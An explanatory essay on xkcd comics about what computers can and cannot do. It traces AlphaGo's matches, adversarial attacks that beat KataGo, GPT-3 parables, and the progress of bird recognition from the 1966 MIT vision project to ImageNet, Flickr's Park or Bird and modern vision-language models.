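On a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other leading programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 behind closed doors in London. Silver and Hassabis called this the first time a program had beaten a professional, but that is true only of games without a handicap on a full-size board. According to the University of Alberta's summary of the matches, AlphaGo won the faster games by only 3–2.

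Fan was well below the world's best. Lee Sedol, whom DeepMind described as the top player of the previous decade, said before his match against AlphaGo in Seoul that he was confident of winning. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 between 9 and 15 March 2016, losing only the fourth game. Jeff Atwood, the programmer who writes Coding Horror, had guessed that AlphaGo would win one or two games. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, written when the score was 3–1, described Go, much as Cueball had, as the last of the classic games in which computers had overtaken people.

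A program exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four games out of five about 19 percent of the time, so the match did not settle which was better. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, and DeepMind retired it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, considers 2017 a reasonable date for superhuman play, more than 30 years after programs passed the level of human beginners. Grace relies partly on the results of a later version, trained entirely by self-play, that won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie. This argument assumes that a program that beats a very strong program would also beat people, which is usually a safe assumption, but researchers have since built a program for which it is false.

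### How a strong amateur beat the programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program built only to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that also combines neural networks with tree search. The attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that amateurs beat it easily. The attacker wins by steering KataGo into an unusual position. It sets up a small group of stones, gets KataGo to build a closed ring around them, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger in time and loses the whole ring at once.

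People can use the same trick. One of the paper's authors, a strong amateur, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at settings that even top professionals normally can't beat. The same player won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS Go server, and also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones. In 2013, Crazy Stone needed four handicap stones to beat a professional.

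KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by also training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired versions by retraining the attacker against them. The retrained attacker won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but a new attacker then won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched much longer before each move. The repairs lowered the attackers' success rate and perhaps narrowed the range of attacks that worked. Nobody seems to have published a complete repair since.

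AlphaGo's results against Lee and Ke still stand, but this shows how much the word "superhuman" depends on match conditions. Neither player could train a program against AlphaGo for months and then copy that program's tricks. Because AlphaGo is retired, nobody outside DeepMind can check whether it had the same weakness.

### Slogans, parables and stories

Cueball gives up too early in the comic, because Megan's script doesn't write parables. Both complete sentences on her screen fit one template, "Computers will never" followed by a verb and a noun. Forty verbs and fifty nouns give 2,000 such sentences, so a script producing thousands per second would run through them all in about a second. Any programmer could have written such a script in 2013. Explain xkcd points out the irony that every slogan the computer produces defends humans.

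A parable needs a story in which something happens to someone and the outcome makes a point. The hover text comes closer to this than the script does, because a human has a comforting thought and a computer in the same room spoils it. A template could not have come close to producing many different stories of that kind.

Explain xkcd records that Gwern Branwen, a writer who had experimented with machine-written poetry, used the language model GPT-3 to generate reassuring parables in 2022. Branwen's page *GPT 3* gives a rough measure of such programs' progress by counting how many samples a person has to read to find one worth showing. Older programs that imitated the word sequences in a collection of text might need hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce one coherent page, even with templates. With the largest version of GPT-2, Branwen read 50 to 100 poems to choose one. With GPT-3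 and a good prompt, the number fell to about five, and sometimes three. These figures reflect one enthusiast's taste, and Branwen knew which program had written each sample.

Branwen wrote that GPT-3 handled satire, fiction and poetry well but still did poorly at common sense that people find effortless after childhood, and called this the latest twist on Moravec's paradox. If so, Cueball's parables were a poor example of something humans do better than computers, because parables are fiction.

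As with Go, some experts had expected a longer wait. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers, who predicted that AI would outperform people at writing high-school essays by 2026 and bestselling books by 2049. Language models were writing competent school essays several years before 2026. A parable is closer in length to an essay than to a bestseller, though it also needs an ending that works.

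### What readers thought people would still do better

Many readers responded to the strip as Cueball does, by naming things computers can't do. On the Go forum, a player called Sampi pointed out that no computer could join the members in grumbling about losing to machines. Novack suggested jokes, because understanding them can take a lifetime's knowledge. "The chickens are ready to eat" has two meanings, while "the peas are ready to eat" has the same grammar but only one meaning. A commenter on Language Log's post *Reassuring parables* predicted that jokes would be the only thing computers never mastered, so everyone who lost a job would become a stand-up comedian.

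The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, was less reassuring. He said that anyone who tries to get computers to do skilled work has plenty of such parables, but that people who try to get humans to do it have a few stories too. More than 30 years earlier, he and Steve Levinson had predicted that computers would take a long time to join easily in human conversation, and that some of the social consequences would be serious and unwelcome. In the comments, he compared lawyers and doctors to the skilled weavers machines had replaced.

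Two days after the comic, a computer science teacher offered programming as an example in *What Are People Better At (Than Computers)* (2013). The teacher wrote that computers that program themselves seemed hardly closer than they had 40 years before, at university. Seven years later, according to Branwen, the programmer Sharif Shameem could ask GPT-3 for "5 buttons, each with a random color and number between 1–10" and often get working code. The teacher's argument that losing to a machine need not spoil a game has lasted better, since golfers who will never beat Tiger Woods still enjoy playing against their children.

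### "Computers vs Humans"

Munroe returned to the subject in August 2017, three months after the Ke Jie match, in "Computers vs Humans" (#1875). According to the transcript in Explain xkcd's *1875*, a laptop gloats to Cueball that computers have finally beaten humans at Go. Cueball, reading on a sofa with his back to it, barely responds. The laptop asks which human ability computers should master next, and he suggests "being too cool to care about stuff". It offers to apply 10,000 years of processor time to the problem, and he tells it that it seems to have lost already. When it complains that this is hard, he says he never noticed.

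In the 2013 comic, Megan defeats Cueball's claim with a few seconds of typing. In *Computers vs Humans*, he picks a contest in not caring, which a computer loses if it makes an effort. One reader objected on Explain xkcd that a real computer would win easily, since it doesn't care about anything. The laptop in the comic loses only because Munroe has made it vain. The hover text adds that deep-learning algorithms are hard to train when most of the positive feedback they get is sarcastic.

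## The 2014 comic about recognizing a bird in a photo

In "Tasks", a man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a user's photo was taken in a national park and whether it shows a bird. She calls the park check an "easy GIS lookup" but says she will need a research team and five years for the bird check. Munroe writes in the caption that in computer science it can be hard to explain the difference between the easy and the "virtually impossible".

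A GIS, or geographic information system, stores maps as data. The app gets the user's coordinates from the phone and the park boundary, as a list of points, from the map. One standard method draws a straight line from the user's position to a point far outside the park and counts how many times it crosses the boundary. If the number is odd, the user is inside the park. Nobody can write such a short rule for recognizing birds, which may be flying, perching or half hidden by a branch, and look different from every side.

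### What MIT planned for the summer of 1966

In the hover text, Munroe gives an example of experts underestimating how hard computer vision is. He writes that in the 1960s, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky assigned a couple of undergraduates to spend a summer programming a computer to identify objects through a camera. Minsky expected them to finish in that time, but half a century later people were still working on it.

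The surviving plan for that summer doesn't quite match the story. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote it in a memo dated 7 July 1966, *The Summer Vision Project*. Papert made Gerald Sussman, an undergraduate, the coordinator and named ten other people to write parts of the system or advise on them. Minsky's name does not appear in the memo. Not all of the people Papert named were undergraduates. Leslie Lamport, who later won the Turing Award, had graduated from MIT six years earlier. In *Summer Vision Programs*, Lamport recalls writing programs for the project that summer but doesn't remember the document that describes them.

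Papert's goals were also narrower than the hover text suggests. He wanted "a significant part of a visual system". In July, the programs were to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces against a uniform background. In August they would move on to objects with more complicated surfaces, such as cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups. The programs would find regions of constant colour or texture, trace their outlines and compare the results with hand-written descriptions of objects. A cylinder, for example, would be described as having one smooth convex face and another bounded by two parallel lines and two curves.

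Explain xkcd repeats the story that Minsky gave Sussman the job, but on the day the comic came out, one reader asked whether any evidence from the time supported it. The memo can't settle this, because Minsky could have spoken to Sussman before Papert wrote it. Munroe's point about the optimism is better supported. Papert's final goal was a program that would name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones, and two months was far too little time for that, even for objects such as cups.

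### The bird question as a yes/no contest

By 2014, researchers had been measuring progress on almost exactly the programmer's question for seven years. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) set out the rules of a contest in which programs judged whether a photo contained at least one object of a given kind. The 20 kinds included birds, buses and sofas. The contest used 9,963 photos, and birds appeared in 330 of the 5,011 that entrants could use for training.

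A program gave each photo a number for its confidence that the photo contained a bird. The organizers then ranked the photos by confidence and calculated the average precision. Suppose that three photos contain birds and a program ranks them first, second and fifth. At those three points, the share of photos so far that contain birds is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, which averages about 0.87, or 87 on the contest's scale. The 2007 rules used a slightly coarser version of this calculation. A perfect ranking scores 100, while a random one would score about 7, because roughly 7 percent of the photos contain birds.

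Programs scored much higher at recognizing birds in photos when researchers switched to convolutional neural networks, the layered pattern detectors that AlphaGo later applied to Go boards. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014), Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues passed each photo through OverFeat, a publicly available network that they did not retrain, and trained a simple classifier on the numbers from one of its later layers. In *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means adapting a network already trained on a large dataset to a new task with few examples.

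| Method | Bird score on the 2007 photos |
|---|---|
| Three earlier systems listed by Razavian and colleagues | 53.8 to 64.8 |
| Hand-designed features, as improved by Chatfield and colleagues | 67.5 |
| OverFeat without retraining | 83.5 to 86.5 |
| Fine-tuned network from Chatfield and colleagues | 92.5 |

The OverFeat results appeared in March 2014, six months before the comic. Chatfield and colleagues posted their paper in May and revised it in November.

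These figures make the older methods look weaker than they were. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that the winner of the last contest, in 2012, scored 80.8 on birds without a convolutional network. That contest used a larger set of photos, so its bird score is not directly comparable with those in the table. But Chatfield and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned network on the 2012 photos, where it averaged 83.2 across all 20 kinds of object, compared with 82.2 for the 2012 winner. The older approach could therefore come close, but it needed a more elaborate system that combined hand-designed features with object detectors and divided each kind of object into subtypes. A programmer could get similar results with a network, which was a general-purpose tool.

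### ImageNet in the month of the comic

The ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest begun in 2010, was much broader. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses is right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winners' errors as 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 in 2011, 16.4 in 2012, 11.7 in 2013 and 6.7 in 2014. The largest drop came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network. The next-best team that year had an error of 26.2 percent. By 2014 almost every team used such networks.

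Russakovsky and colleagues also compared people with GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014. One person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, with an error rate of 5.1 percent against GoogLeNet's 6.8. A second person practised on only 100 and had an error rate of 12.0 percent on a smaller sample, against GoogLeNet's 5.8 on the same images. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author, put the labelling test online so others could try to beat the network.

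People mainly struggled to remember 1,000 categories and to tell similar animals apart. Fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog or species of bird, caused 37 percent of the first person's errors but only 7 percent of GoogLeNet's. The network had more trouble than people did with very small or thin objects, colour filters, and paintings or plush toys. Its trouble with small objects matters for a phone app, because a bird in a holiday snapshot often takes up very little of the picture.

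Even so, a bird was one of the easier things Munroe could have chosen. For each category of object, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result from any 2012 to 2014 entry. When the task was to name an object and draw a box around it, the ten easiest categories were all mammals and birds, with accuracies of 99 to 100 percent. This finding was already in the first version of the paper, posted on 1 September 2014, 23 days before the comic. The hardest category was the space bar of a keyboard, at 23 percent. Natural objects were generally easier than manufactured ones, and objects with some surface texture were generally easier than plain ones.

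### From pixels to "bird"

Flickr, the photo-sharing website, answered the comic with an online tool called Park or Bird. A reader reported on Explain xkcd that the tool was working on 20 October 2014, 26 days after the comic. To answer whether a photo was taken in a park, the tool compared the location stored in the photo file with park boundaries. Flickr's announcement post, *Introducing*, explains the bird question in more detail.

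The photo enters the network as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. In Flickr's example, the first layers detect short lines and corners, later ones detect circles and beaks, and the layers after those detect whole heads and wings. The network develops these detectors itself during training on millions of images, because they help it distinguish one kind of object from another. But in 1966, Papert's team had to decide in advance which properties of an outline mattered.

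At the top, the network produces a short list of numbers that summarizes the picture. Flickr fed this list to more than 1,000 separate classifiers, each of which answered yes or no for one kind of object or scene. A common form of classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> + *b*.

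Here the *x* values come from the network, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the bird score is above zero, the answer is yes. One network that Chatfield and colleagues tested takes a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and reduces its 150,528 numbers to 4,096. A weighted sum of the original pixels would work badly, since moving the bird slightly to the left would change nearly all of them. The 4,096 numbers change much less, so a weighted sum of them is enough.

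Flickr's vision team had been working on this system for about a year and had not built it for the joke. Rob Hess, an engineer on the team, said in TNW's *National park or bird?* (2014) that Flickr already ran every uploaded photo through the same technology to improve search results.

### Whether the research team had already done its five years

According to Explain xkcd, Flickr said the bird check had taken it "less than 5 years to build", but agreed that the problem was hard and that its solution could still improve. Some readers argue that the programmer was right that the task needed a research team and years of work, and that the teams had started before she asked. The PASCAL contest had included birds since 2007, and ImageNet had more than 14 million labelled images by August 2014. Without that work, Flickr could not have built its tool in a year.

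This defends the comic well as history, but defends the programmer's estimate less well. She expects the park check to take only a few hours because other people have already built the satellites and drawn the maps. A commenter called Jules made this point on Explain xkcd in 2020, joking that the "easy" lookup took a minor Manhattan Project and a literal Einstein, since satellite navigation has to correct for relativity. Another commenter, Lupo, replied that the comic is about using something that exists, not inventing it. By that standard, the estimate for the bird check should also assume the tools that existed in September 2014. A programmer could download OverFeat, collect some photos and train a classifier on its output. Someone who knew the field might have had a working version in weeks.

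Few app programmers knew the field, and the methods were very new. Chatfield and colleagues needed between five days and three weeks to train each of their networks on a single graphics card, though they published the finished models. The programmer's estimate would have been reasonable in 2011, but by September 2014 it was about two years out of date.

The estimate also depends on how many mistakes the client will accept, which the comic doesn't specify. Suppose that 66 of every 1,000 photos contain a bird, about the share in the PASCAL training set. A program that finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other photos will raise about 19 false alarms, so nearly a quarter of the photos it flags will not contain a bird. That might be fine for a photo search, but it would annoy someone keeping a record of sightings. Park or Bird also made some odd mistakes, and one user complained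 in 2016 that it did not recognize Big Bird very well.

### The falling cost of the bird check

By June 2016, a commenter on Explain xkcd had pointed to Google's Cloud Vision, a paid service that labels images for any program that sends them, so programmers no longer needed to run a neural network themselves.

Beginners can now also train their own bird recognizer. The first lesson of fast.ai's free deep-learning course, "Is it a bird?", starts from the comic. Students download photos of birds and forests from a web search and fine-tune a small network, which takes a few minutes. This is far less work than it once was, but the exercise is easier than the client's request. The program chooses only between birds and forests, so it can do well by detecting whether the picture is mostly trees, and it has to label even a photo of a bus as one or the other. The PASCAL contest was harder because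 its photos without birds included aeroplanes, cats and many other things. The lesson also depends on a network that other people had already trained on ImageNet, so students do only the last few minutes of a much longer training process.

Willison's *Is it a bird?* (2025) describes a web tool of the same name that uses CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP scores how well a photo matches a phrase, so a programmer can use it to recognize birds without collecting any photos of them. According to the tool's page, the model is a download of about 150 megabytes. Once downloaded, it runs in the user's browser, including on live video from a camera, and sends no images to a server.

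As it became easier to tell whether a photo showed a bird, interest moved to naming the species, which was still difficult in 2014. Razavian and colleagues tested OverFeat on photos of 200 kinds of bird, many so alike that people confuse them. A basic system from 2011 had chosen the right species 17.3 percent of the time. A classifier trained on OverFeat's output reached 61.8 percent, and a rival system that also used the positions of body parts reached 65.0 percent. These tests were easier than ordinary use because OverFeat received a box showing where the bird was. Three days after the comic, a reader wondered whether Munroe had chosen birds as a reference to Birdsnap, a species-identification app from Columbia University.

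Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, now suggests a species from a user's photo. In January 2024, Ars Technica linked the comic to binoculars that identify the birds a user is looking at. A commenter on Explain xkcd credited the Cornell Lab as the real-life research team that the programmer in the comic had asked for.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, can say whether a photo contains a bird, name a likely species and describe what it is doing. But they have made some strange mistakes on pictures that contradict what they learned in training. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by giving an animal an extra leg, and asked leading models to count. The models averaged only about 17 percent correct across animals, logos, board games and other subjects.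 They tended to give the usual number instead of the number in the picture, so a program could recognize a bird reliably and still miss its third leg. The models tested date from the first half of 2025 and are several generations old, so their score is a poor guide to current ones.

### Telling the easy from the "virtually impossible"

Munroe's caption is about explaining the difference between easy and virtually impossible tasks to someone else, and the client in the comic has no way to see that difference. Both requests take one sentence, and a person would find recognizing the bird easier. By September 2014, however, the programmer was also wrong about the bird check, because experience had taught her that computer vision was hard and recognizing birds had recently stopped being hard.

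On the comic's tenth anniversary, Willison argued that its main idea still held, even though checking a photo for a bird had become trivial. Telling easy software projects from hard ones still takes a lot of experience, and he thought language models had made the problem worse. He wrote that they are "terrible at maths" and can't reliably look up facts, the two things people most expect of a computer. They also let many more people write software without that experience. Willison mentioned someone who couldn't understand why a small web app made with the chatbot Claude couldn't analyse images when Claude itself could. A browser security setting stopped the app from contacting the model, which a beginner would have had little chance of guessing.

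Two months earlier, Willison had quoted Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School. Mollick advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI almost manages, and to try them again whenever a new model comes out. The advice would help the programmer in "Tasks", who seems not to have updated her view of what computers can do since about 2012.

Mathematics would have been a sensible entry on such a list in 2024, but not for long. DeepMind announced in July 2024 that its systems had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language and kept to the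 contestants' limit of 4.5 hours for each of the two sessions.
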